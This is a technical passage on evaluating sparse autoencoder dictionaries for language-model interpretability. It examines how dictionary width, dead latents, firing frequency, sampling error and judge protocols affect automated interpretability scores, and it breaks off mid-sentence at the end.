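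The soft-frozen result shows that the interpretability score is a poor test of the decoder, but it is less damaging than it may seem. The score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn. The decoder also had some freedom, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction perpendicular to that vector.

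The frozen encoder is a better baseline for judging when latents fire, and here the gap was much larger. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues do not give this figure for the fully trained SAE, but its mean score of 0.90 implies that at least two thirds of its latents scored above 0.7, since no score can exceed 1. The interpretability scores come from a single run, but the choice of 200 latents cannot explain a difference this large.

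Given these experiments, a higher interpretable-latent rate in one of several dictionaries of the same language model is evidence only that a judge can predict the firing of more latents. The dictionary may not contain more of what the model learned, because latents that fire on single words also raise the rate. An experimenter can check for this by reporting token entropy alongside the scores. Heap and colleagues also found that scores rose with model size in the random models, whose SAEs grew with them, and suggest that more specific latents are easier to classify. If that is right, a wider dictionary could score higher even when the model has learned nothing. To detect this, the experimenter would need a frozen-encoder baseline at each width and L0, since a single baseline could not show whether the baseline score changes with them.

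## Making two dictionaries comparable

Suppose 70% of the latents sampled from one dictionary pass an interpretability test, and 75% of those from a wider dictionary do. The gap may come from the extra width, another difference between the dictionaries, the rule for choosing which latents to score, or chance. Before attributing it to width, L0 or the encoder, an experimenter has to hold the other differences fixed, or at least report them.

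### What to hold fixed

Both dictionaries should come from the same language model. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same L0, larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so 65,000 latents may be enough for one model but too few for a larger one.

The layer and the site within it also matter. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared the residual stream with attention outputs, the vectors that a layer's attention mechanism adds to it. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use. The effective rank was about 90% of the available dimensions for the residual stream and about 60% for attention outputs. In a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, sites with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Comparing a dictionary from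 one site with a wider one from another would therefore mix the effect of width with that of the site.

The dictionaries also need the same training text, ideally in the same order, and the same evaluation text. The choice of tokens can matter too. Karvonen and colleagues leave out start, end and padding tokens because some published SAEs were not trained on them.

L0 is harder to match when an encoder relies on a sparsity penalty. Experimenters can train several dictionaries with different penalties and interpolate between their results, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared reconstruction errors. Suppose two ReLU dictionaries with L0s of 64 and 110 have interpretable-latent rates of 74% and 70%, respectively. Interpolating on a logarithmic L0 scale gives a rate of about 72% at an L0 of 80, which can be compared with the rate for a TopK dictionary with K = 80.

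### Dead latents and the denominator

A dead latent has no activating text, so nobody can judge its meaning. An experimenter can exclude dead latents from the sample or count them as failures, and in wide dictionaries this choice can determine the result.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. By this rule, about 2% of the latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. Now suppose, for illustration only, that 70% of the live latents are interpretable at every width:

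| Width | Dead | Live latents | Rate among live latents | Rate among all latents | Interpretable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 70% | 68.6% | 0.72 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 70% | 45.5% | 1.9 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 70% | 24.5% | 8.2 million |

With the same data, someone could report that width makes no difference, that it cuts the rate by almost two thirds, or that it gives eleven times as many interpretable latents. All three statements would be true. If $\delta$ is the dead share and $R_{\text{live}}$ the rate among live latents, then

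$$R_{\text{all}} = (1-\delta)\,R_{\text{live}}, \qquad \text{number of interpretable latents} = M\,(1-\delta)\,R_{\text{live}}$$

The rate among live latents is the one for predicting whether a latent that fires on some text will make sense. The rate among all latents also reflects the share of latents that are dead. Of the three figures, the count of interpretable latents is closest to the number of concepts a reader could find, although several latents may share a concept. If a paper reports $M$, $\delta$ and one of the rates, readers can calculate the other two figures.

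The share of dead latents depends on the rule for counting a latent as dead. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use 10 million tokens, but *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, counts any latent that never fires on its evaluation set. If a latent fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it doesn't fire in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. A latent that fires once in 5 million tokens on average would look dead in 14% of 10-million-token samples and in 67% of 2-million-token samples. A short test therefore overstates the number of dead latents, especially in a wide dictionary with many latents that rarely fire.

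The share of dead latents at a given width also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in experiments without countermeasures, but only 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary. Two measures made most of the difference: starting each latent's encoder and decoder weights in the same direction, and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Wang and colleagues cut the dead share from 87% to below 1% in dictionaries of a million latents for attention outputs. They did this by starting all latents within the dimensions that the activations use and by changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

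*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 50% to 95% of latents go unused in sparse autoencoders trained on many biology and vision networks. It attributes this to a few activation dimensions that have large values on every input, so most latents are inactive before training starts and stay that way.

A dictionary with fewer dead latents is not always better. In Wang and colleagues' widest dictionaries, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than their new starting weights did alone, but reconstructions were worse. They conclude that the revived latents contribute little. These latents still count as live in the denominator of the interpretable-latent rate, so changing the auxiliary loss could change that rate even if width, L0 and activation rule stay the same.

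Dead latents also distort comparisons between sparsity levels. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage, for a medical search system. In dictionaries of 9,216 latents, the dead share fell from 29% to 14% to 4% as the number of latents firing per embedding rose from 64 to 128 to 256. If 70% of live latents were interpretable at all three settings, the interpretable share of all latents would rise from about 50% to 67%, and lower sparsity would seem to improve interpretability.

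### Why latents fire less often in wider dictionaries

Even with dead latents out of the way, width changes how much text is available for judging each latent. Let $p_i$ be the firing frequency of latent $i$. Adding the frequencies of all latents gives the average number that fire on one token, which is L0:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[f_i(x)>0]\Big] = L_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

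The mean firing frequency is exactly L0 divided by the width $M$, for any encoder. On $N$ tokens, a latent therefore fires $N L_0/M$ times on average. *SAEBench* uses 2 million tokens for its interpretability score. With that many tokens and an L0 of 100, the average is about 12,200 times in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 190 times in one of 1,048,576.

Most latents fire less often than the mean, because a few very frequent ones raise it. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of firing frequency roughly follows a bell curve, whose peak moves to lower frequencies as width grows. The next table assumes such a curve, with a standard deviation of a factor of four, and shows how many latents an experimenter would exclude by requiring at least 100 firings. The factor of four is invented, but the means follow from the formula.

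| Width | Mean firing frequency | Mean firings in 2 million tokens | Latents with fewer than 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 in 164 tokens | 12,207 | 0.3% |
| 65,536 | 1 in 655 tokens | 3,052 | 4% |
| 262,144 | 1 in 2,621 tokens | 763 | 22% |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 10,486 tokens | 191 | 59% |

Such a cut-off can hide a real difference between dictionaries. Suppose 80% of the latents above the cut-off and 50% of those below it are interpretable. The rate among all live latents would then be 80% at the smallest width and 62% at the largest, but scoring only the latents above the cut-off would give 80% for both. Lowering L0 at a fixed width has the same effect because it also lowers the mean frequency.

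Sometimes the cut-off results from the scoring method. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the *SAEBench* protocol and discards any latent that has no activations left once the strongest are set aside, because it would have no importance-weighted passages to test. The study collected more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain. The final sample size therefore does not show how many latents were discarded, and an experimenter comparing widths would need to report that number for each dictionary.

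A cleaner solution is to use more text for wider dictionaries. Matching the average of 12,200 firings per latent at a width of 1,048,576 would take 64 times as many tokens, or 128 million. Judging would take no more compute, since the judge reads only a few passages per latent. But the experimenter would have to run the language model and the SAE on all the extra text.

Comparing only latents with similar firing frequencies removes part of the effect under study, because greater width itself lowers firing frequency. The matched latents may also be unusual. This happened in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model of protein structure. It compared the interpretability of the most and least stable latents and found no difference after matching the two groups by frequency. However, the matching had selected mostly frequent latents,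 and almost none of them were clearly interpretable in either group. A broader sample did show a correlation between stability and interpretability, although this was partly due to latents for single amino acids, which were stable and interpretable by construction. For a comparison of widths, the share of interpretable latents within each of several frequency bands is useful alongside the overall share, but can't replace it.

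### Sampling error and sample size

If an experimenter draws $n$ latents independently and a share $R$ of them pass, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

If 70% of the sampled latents are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 percentage points with 100 latents, ±6 with 200 and ±3 with 1,000. Dictionary width hardly affects these intervals, so a sample of 1,000 gives about the same precision for 16 million latents as for 65,000.

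A difference between two dictionaries contains the sampling error of both. To detect a difference between true rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ with 80% power (that is, in 80% of repeated experiments) at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[R_1(1-R_1) + R_2(1-R_2)\big]}{(R_1 - R_2)^2}$$

latents from each dictionary. For 70% and 75%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so $n$ is about 1,250.

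| True rates | Latents needed per dictionary |
|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,080 |

A study that samples 100 latents per dictionary could easily miss a ten-percentage-point difference in the share that are interpretable, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two encoders are equally interpretable.

Comparing many dictionaries raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Seven encoders form 21 pairs, so even if all seven had the same true share of interpretable latents, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one significant difference on average. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing the main comparison in advance or by using a stricter significance level for each pair.

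### Ratings that share a rater or a dictionary

The formulas above assume that judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to err in the same direction because some raters are stricter than others. In the extreme case, each dictionary is judged by a different rater. If one rater passes 60% of latents and the other passes 80%, the study would find a 20-point gap even if the dictionaries were identical, and rating more latents would not reduce it.

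Even when many raters judge one dictionary, their ratings contain less information than the total suggests. If each rater judges $m$ latents and the correlation between two ratings by the same person is $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

When five raters each judge 30 latents and ratings by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 ratings carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. If every rater judges equal numbers of latents from both dictionaries, without knowing which is which, differences in strictness largely cancel out. The analysis should then compare the two dictionaries within each rater's ratings. If a language model judges all the latents, its strictness cancels out too, but a bias towards certain kinds of latents, such as very specific ones, would still favor the dictionary with more of them.

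Latents from the same dictionary share a training run. SAE training starts from random weights, and a second run with a different random seed produces a somewhat different dictionary. A thousand latents from one run therefore give a good estimate of the rate in that dictionary, but not necessarily of the rate typical for its width or encoder. With $k$ runs, $n$ latents from each and a standard deviation $\tau$ between the true rates of different runs, the standard error of the average rate is

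$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{R(1-R)}{kn}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is three percentage points and $R$ is 70%. Scoring 1,000 latents from one run gives a standard error of 3.3 points, while scoring 250 latents from each of four runs gives 2.1 points. With a single run, the standard error cannot fall below three points, however many latents the judge scores.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained four SAE dictionaries with different seeds and based its conclusions about the physics model only on results that recurred across dictionaries. Fidelity hardly changed between seeds, with an average explained variance of 0.9937 and a spread of 0.0001, but the share of interpretable latents could still vary more. The number of dead latents can certainly vary more. With the auxiliary loss, *Explanations that Transfer* found an average of 38 over three seeds,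 with a 95% confidence interval of ±116.

### The *SAEBench* suite as a controlled experiment

Karvonen and colleagues trained a suite of more than 200 SAEs to make such comparisons possible. The suite covers seven architectures: ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK and p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of firing latents. They trained each architecture at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. All the SAEs take their input from the residual stream at a middle layer, either layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia 160M.

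Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, in the same order and with the same batch size and learning rate (the size of each training update). Researchers can therefore compare three TopK dictionaries that differ only in width, then check whether the pattern holds at other L0 targets and with other encoders.

The control is imperfect because encoders trained with a sparsity penalty may have missed their L0 targets. Karvonen and colleagues average scores over all dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, but the mix of L0 values in that range differs between encoders. They therefore recommend using these averages to study width, not to rank encoders. Seven architectures, three widths, six targets and two models also make 252 combinations, so the suite can include only about one dictionary for each. A pattern that recurs across many combinations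 is therefore stronger evidence than a difference between any two dictionaries.

Using one learning rate for every dictionary is also debatable, because it could suit one width better than another. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of width, so it is a quarter as high for 65,000 latents as for 4,000. Templeton and colleagues tried several learning rates for each dictionary and kept the best. This reduces the risk of favoring one width, but it means that the training settings differ. The same choice arises when comparing encoders, and either approach is defensible if the experimenter reports it.

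### Equal tokens or equal compute

For a fixed number of tokens, the compute needed to train an SAE grows in proportion to its width. The 65,000-latent dictionaries in *SAEBench* therefore took about 16 times as much compute as the 4,000-latent ones. Matching the compute would have meant training the narrow dictionaries on 8 billion tokens or the wide ones on 31 million.

To isolate the effect of width, it makes sense to train both dictionaries on the same number of tokens, whereas equal compute is better suited to finding the best dictionary that a fixed amount of compute can produce. The choice also matters when comparing encoders, because a gated encoder can use up to 50% more compute per training step than a ReLU encoder of the same width, since its loss runs the decoder twice. Giving the ReLU dictionary 50% more latents equalizes the compute, but then the widths differ.

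Templeton and colleagues used a series of smaller runs to find the combination of width and training steps that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and chose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent dictionary accordingly. As the compute budget grew, the best width rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Gao and colleagues object to this approach for SAEs. They argue that a wider dictionary can reach a low reconstruction error more easily, but that researchers want the latents themselves, which may need longer training than a low error requires.

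Gao and colleagues' alternative is to train each dictionary until its error stops improving. The number of tokens this takes grew with the number of latents $M$, roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. By that rule, 65,000 latents need five to six times as many tokens as 4,000, so if both dictionaries get the same number of tokens, the wider one ends further from convergence. In one set of runs, dictionaries of 2,048 latents took about 1 billion tokens to converge, and those of 65,536 took between 2 and 8 billion, depending on the learning rate. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence.

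Wide dictionaries are at risk of undertraining, probably because each latent fires less often. Under TopK and most other rules, a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires. By the frequency formula, with 500 million training tokens and an L0 of 20, the average latent fires about 2.4 million times in a dictionary of 4,096 latents but only 150,000 times in one of 65,536. Rare latents fire far less often than that, and some of them might look uninterpretable or dead only because training stopped too early.

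Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of training length by scoring their 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU dictionaries at several points from the start of training to 500 million tokens. On many of the benchmark's measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens, and later gains were slow. This makes severe undertraining less likely at that width, but they did not run the test on the 65,000-latent dictionaries, and they suggest that larger dictionaries may merit more training.

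If undertraining lowers the interpretable-latent rate, a comparison with equal tokens is biased against wide dictionaries. A higher rate in the wider dictionary would then still be evidence that width helps, but a lower rate could be due to either width or training length. To tell these apart, an experimenter can save copies of both dictionaries during training and score each copy. If the wide dictionary's rate is still rising when training ends, the gap does not yet measure the effect of width.

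## Results by dictionary width

Most published comparisons find that automated interpretability scores rise as dictionaries get wider. However, they report mean scores rather than the share of latents that pass a test, and they only test dictionaries of up to about a million latents. Part of the rise may come from how the scores are calculated.

### Early random samples

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, but the detailed analysis focused on one with 4,096. An evaluator scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, and the latents scored much higher. The researchers argued that the typical latent is interpretable, but this test covered only one width and a very small model.

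A year later, Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 100 latents and 100 neurons chosen at random. Claude 3 Opus described each one and used the description to predict its activations on held-out text. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. The team also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

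In another test, Opus graded how well each latent's description matched the text that activates it, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Randomly drawn latents again scored significantly higher than neurons, this time neurons from the layer just before the SAE's input. Templeton and colleagues hand-picked the report's best-known examples, such as a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for their straightforward meaning, and they warn that these examples do not represent the dictionaries as a whole.

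Neither random-sample test can show an effect of width, because Templeton and colleagues do not say which of their three dictionaries (1, 4 and 34 million latents) the sampled latents came from, and they do not report separate scores for each dictionary. They name the 1-million-latent dictionary only for a different test, which checked whether latents merely copy neurons. In that test, 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

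Scoring each dictionary separately would not have helped much, because the sample had only 100 latents. If a third of them had come from each dictionary and 70% had been interpretable, the 95% confidence interval for each dictionary would have been about ±16 percentage points. The sample was large enough to distinguish latents from neurons because the difference in interpretability between them is large.

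### *SAEBench* from 4,000 to 65,000 latents

The best-controlled evidence on width comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained seven encoder architectures at three widths on the same text in the same order. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how accurately a judge can predict when a latent fires, generally rise with every architecture as width increases from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered also rises, so the wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better too.

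Karvonen and colleagues plot these scores but do not tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Readers who need the effect size for a particular encoder and L0 can look up the scores of individual dictionaries in the group's evaluation browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs.

The rise recurs with seven architectures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 latents scored per dictionary and a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents' scores, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points between two dictionaries' mean scores would be statistically significant, ignoring differences between training runs.

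The main plots average over a range of L0 values, which could distort the measured effect of width if an architecture's wide dictionaries were sparser than its narrow ones. This is mostly not a problem for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, because their training sets L0 directly. Karvonen and colleagues also plot the change from 16,000 to 65,000 latents separately at each sparsity level.

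In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues released an earlier version of the suite, with ReLU and TopK dictionaries at the same three widths, and automated interpretability also improved with width. Many latents in those ReLU dictionaries were dead, and the team later changed the training method. The trend therefore does not seem to depend on one training method, although both versions used the same type of judge and much the same scoring method.

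Undertraining cannot explain the rise either, because training every dictionary on the same number of tokens puts the wide ones at a disadvantage. In the December experiments, the interpretability score rose throughout training on average, so more training would probably have helped the wide dictionaries at least as much as the narrow ones.

Other measures in the benchmark moved the opposite way. With most architectures, for example, feature absorption got worse as width increased.

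### *Gemma Scope* from 16,000 to a million latents

To see whether the trend continues beyond 65,000 latents, Karvonen and colleagues scored dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*, which have up to about a million. Most layers in that collection have dictionaries of only one or two widths, but Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries at seven widths, each double the last, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They call this a "feature-splitting" suite because researchers can use it to trace how a broad latent in one dictionary splits into narrower ones in the next.

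All seven widths use the JumpReLU encoder and the same learning rate, and each comes in several sparsity levels. The amount of training text differs, though:

| Width | Training tokens | Training tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 244,000 |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 122,000 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 31,000 |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 15,000 |
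| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |

Multiplying the last column by L0 gives the average number of times a latent fires during training. At an L0 of 100, that is about 24 million times in the narrowest dictionary and 1.5 million in the widest. Even the figure for the widest is about twice that for the 65,000-latent dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves, where the average latent fires about 760,000 times at the same L0.

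Karvonen and colleagues scored *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They covered three layers in each of the two models and plotted the results against L0, so readers can compare widths at similar sparsity. The interpretability score improved consistently with width in both models.

The number of training tokens doubles from 16,000 to 65,000 latents and again from 131,000 to 1 million, so a higher score after either step could come partly from longer training. The step from 65,000 to 131,000 avoids this problem because both dictionaries trained on 8 billion tokens. It is still less controlled than the comparisons in the purpose-built suite, because training jobs that ran at different speeds did not always process the same data in the same order.

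It is safer to read the results as showing that scores rise with width within each of the two collections than to join them into one curve from 4,000 to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between the collections, which differ in training text, number of tokens, length of the training passages and other settings.

### Other scorers and very narrow dictionaries

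*CE-Bench* (2025), a contrastive benchmark for SAEs, uses a different kind of score and shows the same trend. Across 15 JumpReLU dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, its predicted interpretability score rises strongly and consistently with width. *CE-Bench* interprets this as support for the hypothesis that an SAE needs a large enough dictionary to separate the several meanings of polysemantic neurons.

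This result adds limited independent evidence because the model, layer, encoder and widths all match dictionaries in the suite of Karvonen and colleagues, so the two benchmarks may well have scored the same SAEs. If so, their agreement would suggest that the trend does not depend on one scoring method, but it would not show that the trend holds for newly trained dictionaries. The score is also a prediction of interpretability, not a count of latents that passed a test.

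Fuzzing scores give a rough estimate of the effect of width. Paulo and colleagues found that the median scores of dictionaries with 16,000 and 131,000 latents differed by only about 0.03. Heap and colleagues also saw little difference on Pythia 1B when they changed width and L0 together.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tested small dictionaries of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 latents, allowing only one latent to fire at a time. A language model labelled each latent from its ten strongest examples, then tried to tell five activating examples from five others. Its F1 score combines the share of its picks that activate the latent with the share of activating examples it picked. Mean F1 was highest at 512 latents and lower at 1,024.

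So the score does not rise with width in every setting. But these dictionaries deliberately have fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions, whereas SAEs normally have many more. The experiment was also a search for good settings on one dataset, and a peak at one of six widths could shift with another training run. The results provide little evidence about dictionaries of 16,000 latents or more.

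### What the extra latents represent

Most of the latents in a much wider dictionary are new. Even if every latent in a dictionary of 16,384 had an exact counterpart in the wider one, 75% of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536 would be new, as would more than 98% of those in a dictionary of 1,048,576. The effect of width on the average score therefore depends mainly on how interpretable these additional latents are.

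Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts each dictionary covers. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described each latent, and a human rater checked whether the description specifically picked out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

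Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest was far from complete. It had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them when asked. Some of the added latents covered new topics, such as a group about earthquakes in the dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents that had no nearby counterpart in the dictionary with 1 million. Others were more specific versions of an existing latent, as happens in feature splitting.

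The team then measured how coverage depends on how common a concept is, using between 100 and 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in each category. They estimated a concept's frequency by searching for its name in text resembling the SAE's training data. This is imprecise for words with several meanings, such as "lead", but the pattern was consistent. Let $N$ be the number of live latents. A dictionary became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept at a frequency slightly below

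$$p^{\ast} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

About 1 million latents were live in the dictionary of 1 million, and about 12 million were live in the dictionary of 34 million. The threshold therefore fell from roughly one occurrence in a million tokens to one in 12 million. After Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries approximately overlapped. By the same rule, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

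A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by two latents together, one for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state". A wider dictionary might instead have a single latent for the city, which is easier to find and describe.

This test starts from known concepts and looks for latents that match them, so it misses latents that represent no nameable concept and can't measure the share of latents that are interpretable. It does show that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. Rarity affects the automated score even when the judge is no better at predicting the latents.

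### Easier to describe or only easier to score

A latent with a narrow meaning can be easier to describe. Templeton and colleagues label one latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents "transit infrastructure", which is less precise than "the Golden Gate Bridge". The latent fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and its weak activations include instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

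The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the dictionary of 34 million latents. Its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, but it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. So even a narrower latent can fire on text outside its description. Two hand-picked latents cannot show whether narrow or broad latents are cleaner in general, and rare latents get higher automated scores for other reasons.

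One of these reasons is the mix of four activating and ten random passages in the *SAEBench* test. Latents in a narrow dictionary fire more often, so they fire in more of the random passages. If the judge is better at rejecting passages that don't activate a latent than at recognising those that do, the narrow dictionary will score lower.

A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Take a judge who recognises 70% of activating passages and wrongly picks 5% of the others, at every width. If a random passage activates the latent with probability $q$, the expected score is

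$$s = \frac{4 \times 0.70 + 10\,\big[\,0.70\,q + 0.95\,(1-q)\,\big]}{14}$$

The table applies this to the median latent at an L0 of 80. It uses the earlier bell curve of firing frequencies, which has a standard deviation of a factor of four, and assumes that a latent fires independently on each of a passage's 128 tokens.

| Width | Random passages that activate the latent | Expected score | Balanced accuracy |
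|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 62% | 77% | 82.5% |
| 16,384 | 21% | 84% | 82.5% |
| 65,536 | 6% | 87% | 82.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.4% | 88% | 82.5% |

The score rises by ten percentage points from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, even though the judge's balanced accuracy is the same at every width. The judge's error rates are invented, and real firings cluster in fewer passages, which would make the increase smaller. The score would instead fall with width if the judge recognised activating passages more reliably than it rejected others. But a judge is likely to miss many of the random passages that activate a latent, because they activate it only weakly.

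Most of this artificial rise occurs below 65,536 latents. Above that width, hardly any random passages activate the median latent, so widening the dictionary further adds only about one point. If the scores of two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with 65,000 and 1 million latents differ by much more than that, something else must be responsible.

Random passages cause another problem that balanced accuracy does not fix. Suppose an explainer's descriptions are ten times too broad, so they fit ten times as much text as the latent fires on. A judge that follows such a description exactly will wrongly predict that the latent fires on all the text that fits.

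| Firing frequency of the latent | Frequency of the text described | Random passages the judge gets wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 1 in 100 tokens | 60% | 57% |
| 1 in 50,000 tokens | 1 in 5,000 tokens | 2% | 98% |

This calculation also assumes that tokens are independent. Both descriptions are wrong by the same factor, but the rare latent's description scores almost perfectly because a random passage seldom contains anything that could reveal the mistake.

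Like Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues also compared a trained model with an untrained one. Their TopK dictionaries of 16,000 latents scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability for Pythia 1B than for the same model with its initial random weights, though both scored much higher than a weak baseline that reads the residual stream directly. A modest rise in score with width therefore may not reflect anything the model learned.

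Firing frequency affects fuzzing scores less, because guessing scores 50% at any width. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores differed by only 0.03 between dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents, which suggests that width has little effect once the mix of passages is fixed. However, this is one comparison with one judge, and fuzzing does not test whether the judge can reject similar text on which the latent does not fire.

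Narrow latents therefore score well more easily on tests with random passages. It is not yet known whether they are also easier to describe accurately. An experiment could check this by testing latents from each width on equal numbers of activating passages and closely related counterexamples. If latents from the wider dictionary still scored higher, their descriptions would probably be more accurate.

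### Coverage of the evidence

The comparisons cover widths very unevenly:

| Study | Number of latents | Scorer | Result with greater width |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of Knowledge* | 32 to 1,024 | F1 score of a language-model judge | Highest at 512 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, own dictionaries | 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | Detection by gpt4o-mini | Generally higher |
| *CE-Bench* | 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | Predicted interpretability score | Higher |
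| Paulo and colleagues | 16,000 and 131,000 | Fuzzing by Llama 3.1 70B | Medians about 0.03 apart |
| Karvonen and colleagues, *Gemma Scope* dictionaries | 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 1 million | Detection by gpt4o-mini | Higher |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1, 4 or 34 million, not specified | Prediction of activations by Claude 3 Opus | No comparison by width |

None of the comparisons between widths uses human ratings or reports the share of latents that are interpretable. The two rows with the widest range of controlled results use the same judge and protocol, so a bias in that protocol would affect both. There is fairly strong evidence that gpt4o-mini gets better at predicting firing in random and activating passages as width increases, but much weaker evidence that a larger share of latents has a meaning that a person could state and check.

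There is almost no evidence on the share of interpretable latents in dictionaries with more than a million latents. The random sample of Templeton and colleagues may have come from their dictionary of 4 million or 34 million latents, but it could just as well have come from their smallest one. Their coverage test includes all three and shows that very wide dictionaries contain many latents for recognisable concepts, but it cannot show how many of the other latents are uninterpretable.

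Such a test is difficult partly because it would need so much text. The widest dictionary has about 12 million live latents and an L0 below 300, so the average live latent would fire at most about 50 times in the 2 million tokens that *SAEBench* uses. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 100, the average latent fires about 12,200 times in the same number of tokens. Matching that in the widest dictionary would take roughly 490 million tokens.

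## What wider dictionaries miss: splitting, absorption and sensitivity

Most interpretability tests check whether the text that activates a latent fits a description, but seldom whether the latent fires on other text that fits it. A latent can therefore score well while missing many cases of the concept it seems to represent. On average, latents in wider dictionaries miss more of these cases, even though they have higher interpretability scores.

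### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fit its apparent meaning. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of fitting text on which the latent fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the fitting passages on which the latent fires, $FP$ the other passages on which it fires, and $FN$ the fitting passages on which it doesn't. Take an invented latent that seems to represent legal contracts, and 100,000 passages of which 1,000 are about contracts:

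| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About contracts | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| About something else | 21 | 98,979 | 99,000 |
| Total | 421 | 99,579 | 100,000 |

The latent's precision is 400/421, or 95%, but its sensitivity is only 40%. Suppose a judge with the description "legal contracts" recognises every passage about contracts and takes the *SAEBench* test of four activating and ten random passages. The judge is right about 95% of the activating passages and 99.4% of the random ones, so the expected score is

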